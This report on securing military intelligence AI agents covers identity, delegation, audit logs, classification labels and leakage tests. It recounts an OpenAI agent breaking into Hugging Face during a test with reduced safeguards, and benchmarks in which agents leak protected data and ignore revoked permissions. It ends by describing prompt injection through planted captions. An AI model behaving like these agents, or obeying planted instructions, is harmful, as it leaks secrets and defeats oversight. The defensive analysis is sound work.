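
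Each record also needs a named owner who can correct it, and a deputy for when the owner is away. Otherwise an alert goes to a shared inbox, where several people can see the same outdated entry but nobody is responsible for correcting it. An agent that finds newer evidence should send it to the owner for a decision. It should not edit the authoritative record itself, since a false post could then become an official fact within minutes.

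Conflict alerts must cover material outside the authoritative database. An agent restricted to that database would have missed the 2019 note about Minab, as the staff did. It is safer for the agent to take the current answer from the authoritative record and search the other collections for anything that contradicts it. The alert should show both items with their dates.

Once a record expires, the agent should not use it to make claims about the present. It can still report the last known position if it gives the date and says that the current position is unconfirmed. For a strike, the software should block the target until somebody checks it against recent evidence.

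Commanders will sometimes have good reasons to override a refusal. The software should require the name of the person responsible and a written reason for each record they override, because letting one click dismiss hundreds of warnings would repeat the reported failure in Iran. Checking the records first may also take less time than it seems. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 fixed targets would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts.

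## How does an agent prove who it is and for whom it acts?

Asking for the name of whoever overrides a warning works only if the software can distinguish an officer from the officer's agent, and often it can't. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated their AI agents as separate identities. Another 45.6 per cent ran agents on shared keys, and the rest let agents use credentials meant for people.

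### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

The quickest way to connect an agent to a database is to give it the officer's login, but the log then records the agent's actions as the officer's. If the signals report on the air-defence battery reaches the allied battalion and the officer says the agent sent it, the log cannot show whether that is true.

A borrowed login also lets the agent open everything the officer is allowed to open, including files unrelated to the battery. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns against both effects.

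A shared service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, causes different problems. If ten agents use it, the log records only the account, so an investigator can't tell from the log which agent acted and may not find the person it acted for. The account also needs the combined permissions of all ten. Many such accounts rely on a fixed key, and NIST points out that a key does not prove who is using it. Staff often leave keys in configuration files and logs, where others can copy them. Replacing a leaked key interrupts all ten agents.

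### From registration to a signed request

A better arrangement gives every agent its own identity and also records the person it is serving. It takes five steps:

1. **Registration.** The headquarters enters the agent in a registry, with its owner, its permitted roles and the version of its instructions. Other systems refuse any agent that is not on the list.
2. **Proof of software.** When a copy of the agent starts, a separate program on the same machine inspects it. The program checks, for example, which account the copy runs under and whether the hash of its software matches the approved version. Engineers call this attestation.
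3. **Certificate.** If the copy passes, an issuing service gives it a short-lived certificate for its own public key. The copy keeps the matching private key.
4. **Token.** The officer signs in and assigns a task. The agent presents the officer's token and its own credentials to an authorisation server, which issues a new token. This token names the officer in one field and the agent in another, states what the agent may do and expires soon.
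5. **Request.** The agent signs each request with its private key. The database checks the certificate, the token and the signature before it opens anything.

The signature in the last step covers the address, the time and a number that the agent uses only once. A thief who copies the token from a log therefore cannot use it without the private key. Short lifetimes limit the damage if the thief gets both the token and the key. A 90-day credential stolen at a random moment remains usable for 45 days on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute one.

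Most of this technology exists. NIST recommends building on SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, and OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting a program limited access without giving it a password. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses both in production.

Attestation establishes which software is running, but not what the model will do next. An agent still has a valid certificate after it reads a planted instruction. On a portal such as GenAI.mil, many agents may share the same software and model and differ only in the instructions that staff wrote for them. The registry should include a hash of those instructions, so that any edit to them counts as a change to the agent.

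Some agents work without an officer waiting for an answer. The Pentagon's Agent Network, for example, is meant to scan data continuously, so its tokens would have to identify the person who ordered the standing task. When that person moves to another post, someone else has to take over the task or the agent should stop.

### The overlap rule

An agent's effective authority should be the overlap of what the person, the agent and the task each allow. Suppose a headquarters has four collections: supply records (A), social-media posts (B), imagery reports (C) and signals reports (D). A liaison officer from the allied battalion may open A, B and C. The agent may open B, C and D. The officer asks for the latest imagery of the orchard, a task that needs only C. Then

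effective authority = person ∩ agent ∩ task = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} ∩ {C} = {C}.

Each limit prevents a different problem. The limit on the person stops the agent from opening signals reports for an officer who is not allowed to see them. The limit on the agent keeps it out of supply records, which nobody approved it to handle. The limit on the task stops it from opening social-media posts, where someone may have planted instructions for it.

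Someone other than the agent has to set the task's limits, or the agent could ask for access to everything. For routine work such as a daily battery summary, a headquarters can write a template listing the collections the task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using cryptographic checks to confirm that nobody has altered a task's definition, and barring agents from changing their own privileges.

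The rule also blocks some useful work. For example, an officer may need to know whether a building is on a protected list without being allowed to read the list. An agent with wider access than the officer could check, but it could also reveal the whole list. A safer option is to build a separate service that answers only yes or no, and to let the list's owner decide who can query it.

### Hand-overs to other agents

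An agent may pass part of its work to a sub-agent, which then needs a token of its own. The overlap rule applies again at each hand-over:

new authority = old authority ∩ what the sub-agent may do ∩ what the sub-task needs.

An overlap cannot contain anything missing from one of the sets, so authority can only stay the same or shrink. For example, if the agent asks an image-measuring sub-agent with access to C and D to compare two reports from C, the sub-agent gets only those two reports. Expiry times should follow the same rule, so if the first token expires at 10:15, the second should expire no later than that.

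If a sub-agent used its full permissions, the first agent could get around any limit on its own access by asking a more privileged agent for help. After a few hand-overs, an agent could be using authority that the officer never had and nobody meant to grant.

This is hard to enforce between different systems. OAuth handles one hand-over well, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised a particular action at the third or fourth hand-over. Systems also describe permissions in different terms, so software cannot easily check whether "read imagery" is narrower than "analyst access". A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, is intended to solve part of this problem, but its security section was still a placeholder reading "TODO Security" when the survey appeared in April 2026.

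An agency can avoid much of the problem on its own network by having one server issue every token, because that server can calculate the overlap itself. It cannot do this when the next agent belongs to an ally. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that once several organisations run agents in a shared environment, none of them can control the whole system alone, and they need rules agreed in advance.

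### The confused deputy

The allied liaison officer is not allowed to open signals reports but could ask an agent that is. The request could be as harmless-sounding as "Summarise everything on the battery since midnight." If the database checks only the agent's permissions, it will release the signals report to the agent, and the officer will learn about the 04:10 transmission from the summary. Nobody has stolen a password, and the log shows only routine access by an authorised agent.

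The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the confused-deputy problem with an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

Checking every request against both names prevents this. When the agent asks for the signals report, its token shows that it is acting for the liaison officer, so the database refuses the request. A single check at the start of the session is not enough. The directorate describes a customer-service agent that keeps relying on its first approval after an attacker has taken over one of its components. An officer's permissions can also change during a long task.

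Ordinary software, not the language model, has to make these checks, as with signatures. NIST takes this view in ten design principles it published in October 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that the principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Stopping a confused deputy takes several of them together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that do not depend on a model's judgement.

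Asking the officer to approve each request is a poor substitute. NIST warns that people who see too many approval prompts start clicking "allow" without reading them. A headquarters could instead have the officer approve a plan for the whole task, and ask the officer again only when the agent needs something outside that plan.

An agent's access to tools needs checks too. Otsuka and colleagues criticise the Model Context Protocol, which the DIA is adopting, because an agent that signs in to a server gains access to every tool there, with no separate check for each. A tool call also carries no reference to the consent or policy that authorised it. The DIA could add the missing check and reference by putting a gateway in front of each tool, but it has not said publicly whether it will.

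Per-request checks still miss some leaks. An American officer may be entitled to read the signals report and to send messages to the allied battalion. The database and the messaging system would then rightly let the officer's agent do both. To catch a leak, software would have to detect that the message contained information from the report.

### Official advice and the missing parts

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers most of this arrangement. Setting its recommendations beside the survey by Otsuka and colleagues shows which of them an agency can follow now:

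| Recommendation of the five countries | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own keys or certificate | Available, but products use incompatible formats |
| Agents and services authenticate each other when they connect | Available |
| Agents give fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged request | Available |
| Agents prove that they run unmodified code | Available for the software, but not for the model's intentions |
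| Every delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants | Works for one hand-over; no production standard for longer chains |

Under the guidance, organisations should also regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. An unregistered agent may be an intruder, but more often it is probably one that a staff member built and forgot to report.

NIST is working on more detailed instructions. In February, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, used a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, and how an organisation should issue and revoke an agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update. The ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity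 Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples, based on laboratory tests of commercial products. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since September.) Agencies already building agents must choose a design before the guide is published.

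Otsuka and colleagues argue that more engineering alone will not close the remaining gaps. They name five:

- No credential can show that an agent is still pursuing its user's purpose.
- Responsibility becomes untraceable after several hand-overs.
- Someone can copy an agent and run many instances under one identity, and existing defences only make this harder.
- Organisations cannot see many of the agents they are supposed to govern. In the industry survey, they reported 82 per cent confidence in their ability to govern agents but monitored or secured only 47 per cent of them on average.
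- Nobody has good figures for what all this checking costs across a large fleet of agents.

The first gap matters more for prevention than for accountability. An investigator can hold someone responsible for a leak without proving what the model was "trying" to do, just as a database can reject a request without information about its purpose. Longer chains are the more urgent problem for intelligence work, because agents from different agencies and countries will have to exchange material.

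Strict registration can also backfire. Otsuka and colleagues warn that staff whose agents get blocked may run them on unapproved systems, where no log exists. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by having its portal automatically register each new agent, with the creator as its first owner.

### What a log must hold

A log of actions shows that an agent opened a signals report, but not whether it had the authority to. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) therefore recommend recording where each action came from, what authority the agent had and the circumstances in which it acted. Investigators could then trace how authority passed from one agent to the next.

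In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) tested how much an investigator can recover from an agent's computer. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and gave it a series of tasks. After each task, they copied the disk and compared it with the previous copy to find the traces the task had left.

| What a log should hold | Example from the battery summary | Recovered from OpenClaw? |
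|---|---|---|
| The request | The officer's words and the time | Yes |
| The agent's set-up | Model, instructions and available tools | The model, yes; full instructions and tools, not reliably |
| Hand-overs | Which sub-agent got which task | Usually |
| Actions | Searches, documents opened, messages sent | Yes, with inputs and results |
| The model's input | The exact text of the four items and the instructions | No |
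| The model's reasoning | Why it wrote "remains at the quarry" | Only what the model's supplier released |

Some of the surviving traces could mislead an investigator. When OpenClaw's main agent gave a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript recorded the instruction as if it came from a user. An investigator who didn't connect the two transcripts could blame a person for something the main agent had started. OpenClaw also deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, so any evidence they held of a leak on Friday would be gone by Monday.

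An intelligence agency can avoid missing input by logging everything its software passes to the model. GenAI.mil runs about 25,000 agent sessions a day. At five megabytes of text per session, which is a high estimate, the log would grow by 125 gigabytes a day, or about 46 terabytes a year, a modest amount for a large organisation. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the log would contain a copy of everything the agents had read. Where another system already keeps each version of a document, the log could store only the version number and a hash.

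An investigator can hope to establish what an agent received and did, but often not why it acted as it did. Gruber and Hilgert found that some suppliers release only summaries of what a model wrote while working out its answer. Even a complete set of inputs would not guarantee a single explanation, because a language model can respond differently to identical input.

Logs also need protection from the agents. The Australian Signals Directorate advises running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person reviews it. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim instead of evidence. The database's record that someone opened the signals report is more reliable than the agent's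 statement that it did not.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Tracing an agent is much harder when it belongs to someone else. In July 2026 an agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The company detected the intrusion, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible. Hugging Face could not tell which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). About a week later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion during a test for which it had reduced their safeguards.

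OpenAI may not have recognised its agent immediately either. Smith, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, cites a Reuters report that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI linked it to its agent only several days later. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why a detailed log was not enough to identify an attacking agent. The victim could see what the agent did, but not which account was paying for the model. The model's supplier had records of every account and session, but no quick way to tell which matched an attack elsewhere. The two companies identified the agent only when their separate investigations connected.

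Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an agent to the logs of the company that supplies its model. An authorised investigator places an unusual string, such as an invented reference number, in material the agent is about to read. The agent then sends the string to its model as part of the text, and the supplier can search its logs for it within a narrow time window. Chocron and colleagues report nearly perfect detection when the operator does not try to evade it. For operators who rewrite incoming text, they instead use signals that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject and tone.

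This would help with a careless company, but less with a hostile intelligence service. The method works only if the supplier keeps logs and cooperates, and it does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. An intelligence service could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so there would be no supplier to ask.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but they refused because the logs contained live attack commands, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company then ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own hardware. Armed forces should expect the same problem. Military investigators could not send such logs to an outside supplier, so they would need a suitable model already installed on the classified network.

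Tracing can take much longer than it did here. The TechRadar article mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days. Logs kept for only a month would have been useless in both cases.

Armed forces have an advantage with their own agents because they control both the agent and the databases it uses. If every request carries a number that appears in both the agent's logs and the database's logs, an investigator can match the entries in minutes. Allies would have to agree on such a number, and on how long each side keeps its logs, before their agents start exchanging reports.

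## What may an agent read, and what may it pass on?

If an agent is allowed both to read the signals report and to write to the allied battalion, checking each request cannot stop it from passing on the 04:10 transmission. To prevent that, software has to track information from the documents an agent reads to the text it sends. Computer scientists call this information-flow control and worked out its basic rules in the 1970s, partly for military computers that held files at several levels of classification.

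### No reading up, no writing down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, described such a computer mathematically. Both worked at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the American government. The model that grew out of their report has two main rules:

- A program may not read anything above the clearance of the person it works for.
- A program may not write to any place below something it has already read.

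The read rule keeps a Top Secret file away from an agent whose officer has only a Secret clearance. Even when the agent may open a Secret file, the write rule stops it from copying a paragraph from that file into an unclassified email. Cleared officers have more freedom. They can read a Secret report and later write an unclassified letter, because the armed forces trust them to keep the two apart. The armed forces have no comparable reason to trust a program. This caution suits language models, since any text in a model's input can affect everything it writes afterwards.

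*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes early systems that gave each program one fixed class, which was both the highest it could read and the lowest it could write. An agent fixed at Secret could never send an unclassified message. If the agent's class instead rises with what it has read, it can send an unclassified message before it opens any Secret files.

Searching can also break the write rule, because an agent has to send a query. If it has just read the signals report and asks a public search engine about orchards near the river crossing, it has written something derived from a Secret report to the open internet. It is safer to copy public material to the classified network in bulk and have the agent search the copy there.

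### How labels combine

A summary draws on several items, so the software needs a rule for labelling the result. Denning's rule picks the least restrictive label that is still at least as strict as the label of every input. The summary takes the highest classification among its inputs and may go only to recipients whom all the inputs have in common. If *L* is an item's level and *R* is the set of its permitted recipients, then

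(*L₁*, *R₁*) ⊕ (*L₂*, *R₂*) = (max(*L₁*, *L₂*), *R₁* ∩ *R₂*).

Adding an item can never widen the readership, just as a hand-over between agents can never widen their authority. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applied labels of this kind to agents. *APPA*, a 2026 design, intersects the lists of authorised readers whenever an agent takes in new material.

American staff already follow nearly the same rule by hand. ODNI's marking manual, which the office released with redactions in 2021, requires a mark on each paragraph and an overall marking on the document that matches the highest level of any paragraph. If one paragraph is closed to foreigners, the whole document is too. The document is also closed to them if two paragraphs are releasable to different countries and no foreign country appears on both lists.

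For the air-defence battery, assume that the database entry is Confidential and releasable to the ally:

| Item | Level | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Signals report | Secret | Americans only |
| Imagery report | Secret | Americans and the ally |
| Social-media post | Unclassified | Anyone |
| Database entry | Confidential | Americans and the ally |
| Summary of all four | Secret | Americans only |
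| Summary without the signals report | Secret | Americans and the ally |

Information can also escape when an agent copies nothing. Denning gives the example of a program that sets *b* to zero only if *a* is zero. Anyone who knows that *b* started at a nonzero value can learn whether *a* was zero by checking *b* afterwards, even if the program never changed it. An agent would leak information in a similar way if it sent the allies a fresh imagery summary only on mornings when the battery's radar had transmitted. Every word would be releasable, but the arrival of the message would reveal the intercept. The label therefore has to cover the decision to send as well as the text. Sending the allied summary at the same time every day avoids this leak.

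### One label for the session or one for each item

The strictest way to enforce these rules is to give the agent's entire working session one label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system in which the session is labelled protected as soon as the agent reads one protected record. The software then blocks every write to a public destination unless a separate checker clears it. The checker sees only the content and the destination, and can answer only "safe" or "blocked". The software tracks the labels outside the language model, so an attacker who manipulates the model cannot change them. The paper reports very low leakage, but the system's guarantee depends on the checker, because any text it wrongly clears will go out.

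*AgentKernel* (2026) argues that session labels catch every leak but make an agent's memory almost unusable, because one untrusted or restricted item affects how everything else in it is labelled. Its own design labels each remembered item according to the sources that support it. If the software misses one of those sources, the label will be too weak. Someone could cause this error with a document written to obscure where its information came from.

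An intelligence staff could use both methods. Item labels are good enough for drafts that stay with the American staff, because nothing has gone abroad yet if a label is wrong. A session label is safer for anything that goes to an ally without a person reading it first.

### How American agencies must mark what an AI writes

ODNI's Directive 505 requires the chief AI officer of each intelligence agency to decide whether an AI could plausibly reveal or reproduce classified material it has taken in. If it could, staff give its output the highest classification and most restrictive control markings found in that material, though they may choose different markings if established classification guidance warrants them. If it could not, staff mark its output as they would comparable work done without AI.

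The rule depends on what the AI has been exposed to, whereas an ordinary marking depends on what a document contains. An analyst who read the signals report last month can still write a releasable summary of today's imagery, but by default an agent that remembers the report cannot, even if its summary is unrelated to the intercept.

Long-term memory makes this problem severe. Suppose an agent reads 40 items a day and one in a hundred is closed to foreigners. The chance that it has seen no such item is 67 per cent after one day, 13 per cent after five days and practically zero after a month. From then on, even its summary of a newspaper article would be closed to foreigners unless classification guidance allowed an exception. The agency could clear the memory after each task, but then the agent would lose what it had learned about the battery. A better solution is to keep a separate memory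 for each group of recipients, so that a session writing for the ally can open only the memory that is releasable to that ally.

The directive does not specify whether an agency should assess the model, the agent or the individual session. It makes sense to assess each agent together with its memory if the underlying model keeps nothing between sessions. This would change if the model were trained further on classified reports, because any agent built on it might then reproduce them.

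Agencies may also disagree about the same product. One agency could release a summary to foreigners while another withholds a summary that the same model wrote from the same reports. The directive instructs ODNI's chief AI officer to develop guidelines for these decisions and to resolve conflicts between agencies.

### Why most long summaries would be closed to allies

Combining labels strictly can make almost everything unreleasable. If each source is releasable to an ally with probability *p*, independently of the others, a summary of *n* sources is releasable with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* at 0.8, this gives:

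| Sources in the summary | Chance that the ally may have it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

The real figures are probably higher, because related reports tend to have the same markings. Ten reports from the same imagery programme, for example, may all be releasable or all be closed. But an agent usually searches across programmes and can read more sources than a person would, which lowers the figures.

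Marking each sentence separately allows most of a summary's content to be released. If each of ten sentences uses one source, an average of eight can be released, although the whole summary usually cannot. The agent's provenance record makes this practical because it already links every sentence to its sources.

Choosing sources with lower classification also makes a summary more likely to be releasable. When similar reports are equally credible, ODNI tells analysts to use the one with the lowest classification. Suppose the agent can find two reports for every fact, and each is independently releasable with probability 0.8. At least one of the two is then releasable 96 per cent of the time, and the chance that a summary of ten facts is releasable rises from 11 to 66 per cent (0.96¹⁰).

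In the United States, ODNI's manual requires the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive applicable controls, so marking everything at the highest level is not a safe default there either.

### Trimming the full summary or writing a new one

An agent can produce the allied version by writing the full summary and then removing what the ally may not see. This keeps the allied text close to the American one, so an officer can compare them line by line. But the model making the cuts has read the signals report. It may delete the sentence about the radar but leave in a "very likely" that was based on it. A search for forbidden words would miss this.

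The alternative is to start a new session that receives only releasable documents. This leaks less, because the model cannot repeat an intercept it has never seen. The new session also needs a neutral request and its own search. If the officer's question mentions 04:10, or an agent that has read the intercept chooses the documents, the secret can still influence the text.

A new session that writes a report without seeing the restricted original can leave out information, and sometimes the omission is dangerous. Suppose a report closed to foreigners reveals that the launchers in the orchard are inflatable decoys and that the real ones stand beside a bridge. The new session would tell the allied helicopter crews to avoid the orchard and might send them over the bridge. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive on cut-down versions of reports, requires American agencies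 to keep the facts and judgements in these versions consistent with the original. A session that has never seen the original cannot check whether its version is consistent.

Writing afresh is still the better method if an officer who may read everything compares the two versions before release. If the allied text is dangerously wrong, the officer can withhold it and ask the agency that supplied the secret to approve one safe sentence, such as "avoid the bridge". The same 2012 directive lets staff propose wording but requires the agency's approval. It allows seven days for a routine request and 24 hours for one involving an immediate threat to the United States or its people.

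ODNI's *Multi Audience Tearline* specification provides a machine-readable format for documents with parts for different audiences. Software can use the format's markings and information about the reader to help deliver the right version, but the format does not establish that its wording is safe for that reader.

### When the originator must agree

An agent is not always free to share a report with someone who has the right clearance and nationality. American agencies mark some reports ORCON, for originator-controlled. ODNI's 2012 guidance, *Application of Dissemination Controls*, lets recipients share these reports within their own organisation and with certain headquarters and subordinate offices, but requires the originator's advance permission to send them further. The same limit applies to any analysis that includes part of the report, so an agent cannot avoid it by paraphrasing.

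Recipients also need permission before they take investigative, operational or legal action based on an originator-controlled report. This matters for systems such as Agent Network, which are meant to turn intelligence into options for commanders. If an option relies on such a report, the software should attach the permission requirement to the option. Otherwise a commander could approve a strike without knowing that another agency has to agree.

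Originators have three days to review a request and should generally decide within seven. For time-critical matters, including military operations, they must answer within 24 hours. An agent that writes a summary in seconds may wait far longer for permission to pass it on. If a battery moves once every three days on average, as assumed earlier, it has a 72 per cent chance of still being in place after 24 hours and a 37 per cent chance after three days. Originators can avoid much of the delay by approving recipients beforehand, and ODNI requires them to record such approvals in a form that both people and machines can read.

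Agents could make this system more reliable than it is with people alone. An undated CIA memorandum notes that readers of the agency's reports occasionally failed to get clearance before using them in finished intelligence and briefings. A program can trace every sentence in a summary to its sources and hold the summary if any source needs clearance. ODNI's technical rule for access to originator-controlled data already covers "non-person entities" as well as people.

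A simple ordering of labels cannot express a condition such as "ask the originator first". *SPA* (2026), which adapts information-flow control to agents that keep their memory between requests, notes that richer policies can. The guarantees these policies offer then depend on someone having written a correct and complete policy for each tool.

### Lowering a marking and crossing between networks

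If every program followed the write rule without exception, information could never move to a lower level, so armed forces authorise certain people to make exceptions. A separate ODNI guidance document from 2014, also titled *Application of Dissemination Controls*, lets an American foreign disclosure officer re-mark a report after its originator has cleared it for a new recipient. The officer must do this before the report leaves the US government, and somebody must keep a version with the original markings. An originator can also mark a report RELIDO, which lets the disclosure officer decide whether to release it to foreign recipients.

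An agent can prepare these decisions by showing the officer the sentence, its sources and a proposed marking. It should not be able to lower the marking itself, because a mistaken or manipulated model could then lift its own restrictions.

Another American marking, DISPLAY ONLY, allows foreign partners to see a document but not to keep a copy in any form. Rules like this were written for human readers. If an allied officer's agent reads the document from the screen, the agent's memory and logs may retain the full text. Allies would have to ban agents from these viewings or agree on what an agent must delete afterwards.

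The final technical barrier is usually a cross-domain guard, a device that inspects data passing between networks of different classification. When the agent sends its allied summary, the guard can check that the handling label permits the destination, that a valid signature ties the label to the text, and that the file contains no hidden data or forbidden words. It then releases the file, rejects it or holds it for a person to review.

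A guard works best with messages in a fixed format. If a message may contain only a unit type, a grid reference and a time, the guard can check each field against a list or a range. Free text is much harder to check. "The battery was active near the crossing early today" contains no forbidden word, and a guard that relies on the message's label would let it through. A headquarters could send urgent warnings automatically in a fixed format and have a person review longer summaries. A fixed format does not protect the intercept if the agent fills in a grid reference taken from it.

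### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

A summary can be more sensitive than any of its inputs, but Denning's rule assumes that it can't. Suppose three unclassified notices show that the brigade's engineers have ordered extra bridging equipment, that its hospital has cancelled leave and that its weather office now measures the river every hour. Together they suggest that the brigade is about to cross the river. An agent following Denning's rule would combine the three labels and mark the summary Unclassified.

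ODNI's manual describes classification by compilation, in which a combination of information can need a higher marking than any of its parts if it reveals a connection that none of them reveals alone. Combining the parts' labels therefore gives only a minimum marking for the whole. The person who marks the combination must explain why it needs the higher marking and when the parts do not need it. If no classification guide covers the combination, an official with the authority to classify new information has to decide.

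Agents make the problem worse because they combine more material than a person could. A thousand notices form 499,500 pairs, and nobody can write a rule for each. Staff can list the combinations they already know to be dangerous, such as a unit's equipment together with its timetable, and have the software block any summary that contains both. They can also have a person review any summary for a wider audience that draws many facts about one unit from different collections. The software should count facts across requests, because someone could assemble the same picture by asking one harmless question a day.

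### The opposing duty to share

Withholding information from someone who needs it can also get people killed. In early 2000 the CIA learned that two suspected al-Qaeda members had attended a meeting in Malaysia and that one of them held an American visa. The agency did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. Both men were in the United States by then, and in September they helped hijack the aircraft that struck the Pentagon.

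Congress passed a law in 2004 to strengthen sharing, and ODNI's *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information within the Intelligence Community* (2009), known as Directive 501, put part of it into practice. It gives American agencies a "responsibility to provide". They must normally let authorised staff of other agencies discover that information exists, even if those staff cannot yet open it. When those staff ask for it, the official in charge must presume that they need to know. The official may refuse because of the risk only if specific facts show that the danger of sharing significantly outweighs the need, and must also weigh the risks of refusing, including mistaken analysis. The official must give a written reason for refusing, and the person who asked can demand a formal review.

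Sharing also carries risks. *Information sharing*, a chapter in the report of the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, says that people too rarely mention the competing duty to protect sources and methods. It recommends managing the risk through commonly accepted principles.

ODNI extends the responsibility to provide to AI. When relevant to analytic standards, agencies must follow Directive 501 in giving an AI access to data and in giving people access to its output. An agent that skips every file it cannot open without reporting it would undermine this, because the officer would assume the summary was complete. The agent should report that a relevant item exists and name the official who can release it, unless the agency has exempted the item from discovery.

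Directive 501 covers sharing between American agencies, so the allied battalion has no such right. Telling the battalion that something is missing could itself reveal the intercept. ODNI does encourage agencies to prioritize sharing analysis with NATO and the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) when appropriate.

### Do agents keep to the limits?

Public tests suggest that agents often pass on information they should withhold, even when nobody is trying to trick them. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents everyday office tasks in a simulated set of apps that included a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each of the 117 scenarios specified what the agent had to share with a recipient and what it had to leave out. In one, a user asked the agent to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that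 also included personal items. The agents leaked something in 67.9 per cent of cases on average, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half of their scenarios.

These rates exaggerate the everyday risk because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which other agents had both completed the task and leaked. They treat the results as a comparison between agents, not an estimate for real use. In runs where the agent attempted the task, three simple countermeasures cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the agent more likely to include the information it had to share.

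*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher test. Its 208 scenarios placed agents with persistent memory, files and tools in groups with different permissions. Each scenario included an attempt to extract protected information or misuse old permissions. In 96 of them, someone's role, membership or relationship to another group changed before the decisive step.

| Test and agent | Completed the task | Leaked protected information |
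|---|---|---|
| Goel and Gurevych: Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 14% |
| Goel and Gurevych: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 98% |
| Chen and colleagues: OpenClaw with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 29% |
| Chen and colleagues: OpenClaw with Qwen 3.8 Max | 96% | 47% |

An agent's success at its tasks is therefore no evidence that it protects information. The tests are too different to compare their leakage rates directly, and newer models may leak less. Chen and colleagues also found that the same model could behave differently in different agent software, so an agency has to test the complete system.

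Agents in their test repeatedly ignored the withdrawal of a permission. In a headquarters, an agent might keep sending summaries to a liaison officer who had moved to another post. With Qwen, the violation rate rose from 44 per cent in stable groups to 51 per cent after a change, while with Gemini it fell slightly. Software that checks a current list of permissions each time an agent sends something would address this more reliably than a reminder in the agent's instructions.

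*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that tests usually reset the agent between tasks, so they miss leaks that develop over time, such as when the agent carries information from one user to the next. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a June 2026 survey, found no test that followed one privacy policy through databases, document searches, tools, memory and messages to other agents. *CoSec*, which appeared three months later, covers several of these routes together.

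A test must also penalise an agent for withholding information it should share, because an agent that refuses every request never leaks. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) counts an agent as correct both when it shares information with people who should have it and when it withholds information from people who should not. An agent that never warned the allied battalion about the orchard would fail by that measure.

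None of these tests used military markings, but a headquarters could build one that does. Staff would plant invented facts in restricted practice reports, have the agent write summaries for allies for several weeks without clearing its memory, and count the planted facts that appear and the releasable facts that are missing. If 300 independent summaries contained no leak, staff could be 95 per cent confident that the true leak rate was below 1 per cent. If the agent wrote 100 such summaries a day, a rate just under 1 per cent could still mean almost one leak a day.

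## What if a collected document contains instructions for the agent?

An agent that follows every handling label can still leak information if an outsider can give it instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an agent will read, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. The attacker needs no account on the agent's network. For example, whoever posted the photograph of the launcher could have added a caption asking an American agent to send its summary to someone else.

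### Reading the enemy's words

An AI agent in military intelligence reads social-media posts, intercepted messages and captured files written by people who may want to sabotage it, whereas most office agents read mainly what colleagues and customers wrote. A high classification doesn't protect the agent, because a Secret signals report can quote the enemy's words from an intercepted conversation.

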